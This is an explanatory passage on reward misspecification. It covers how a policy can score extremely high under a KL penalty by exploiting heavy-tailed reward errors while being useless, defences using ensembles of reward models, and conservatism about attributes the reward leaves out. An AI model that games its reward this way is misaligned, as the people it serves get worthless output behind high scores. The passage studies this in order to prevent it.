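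A small divergence can also come with a large change in reward. Suppose a reward model scores one worthless answer ten million times higher than usual, and the base model gives that answer with a probability of one in a million. A new policy that gives it 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base model would diverge by only 0.12 bits, but its average score would be about 10,000 times higher. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are relatively common, some policies can get arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the base model. The reward models they measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, for which a KL penalty works much better, but they warn that future sources of reward may not.

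### Caution where the reward is uncertain

A system can instead avoid options whose scores are uncertain, like the cautious learner in Zhu and colleagues' example. A common way to do this is to train several reward models and optimise the lowest score that any of them gives each answer. Wolf and colleagues tried this with the reward models from successive rounds. With models of 160 million parameters, it did nearly as well as pooling all the comparisons, but with 70 million it did considerably worse. The method also requires running every reward model on every answer, and it can't detect an error that all of them share.

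Too much caution prevents a system from doing anything useful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a system that might sacrifice any amount of an attribute its reward leaves out for a tiny gain in one it covers. A person who wants the best guaranteed result would switch this system off immediately and gain nothing from it.

A milder rule is to leave alone whatever the reward doesn't cover. In the ten-goods example, the system would keep the other three goods at half a unit each and divide the remaining 8.5 units among the seven. The sum of square roots would then be 9.8 instead of 8.4, and the product would be 0.49 instead of zero. The system wouldn't need information about how much people value the three goods, but it would have to identify them as things its actions could affect. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to be difficult when there are many such attributes and nobody has listed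 them.
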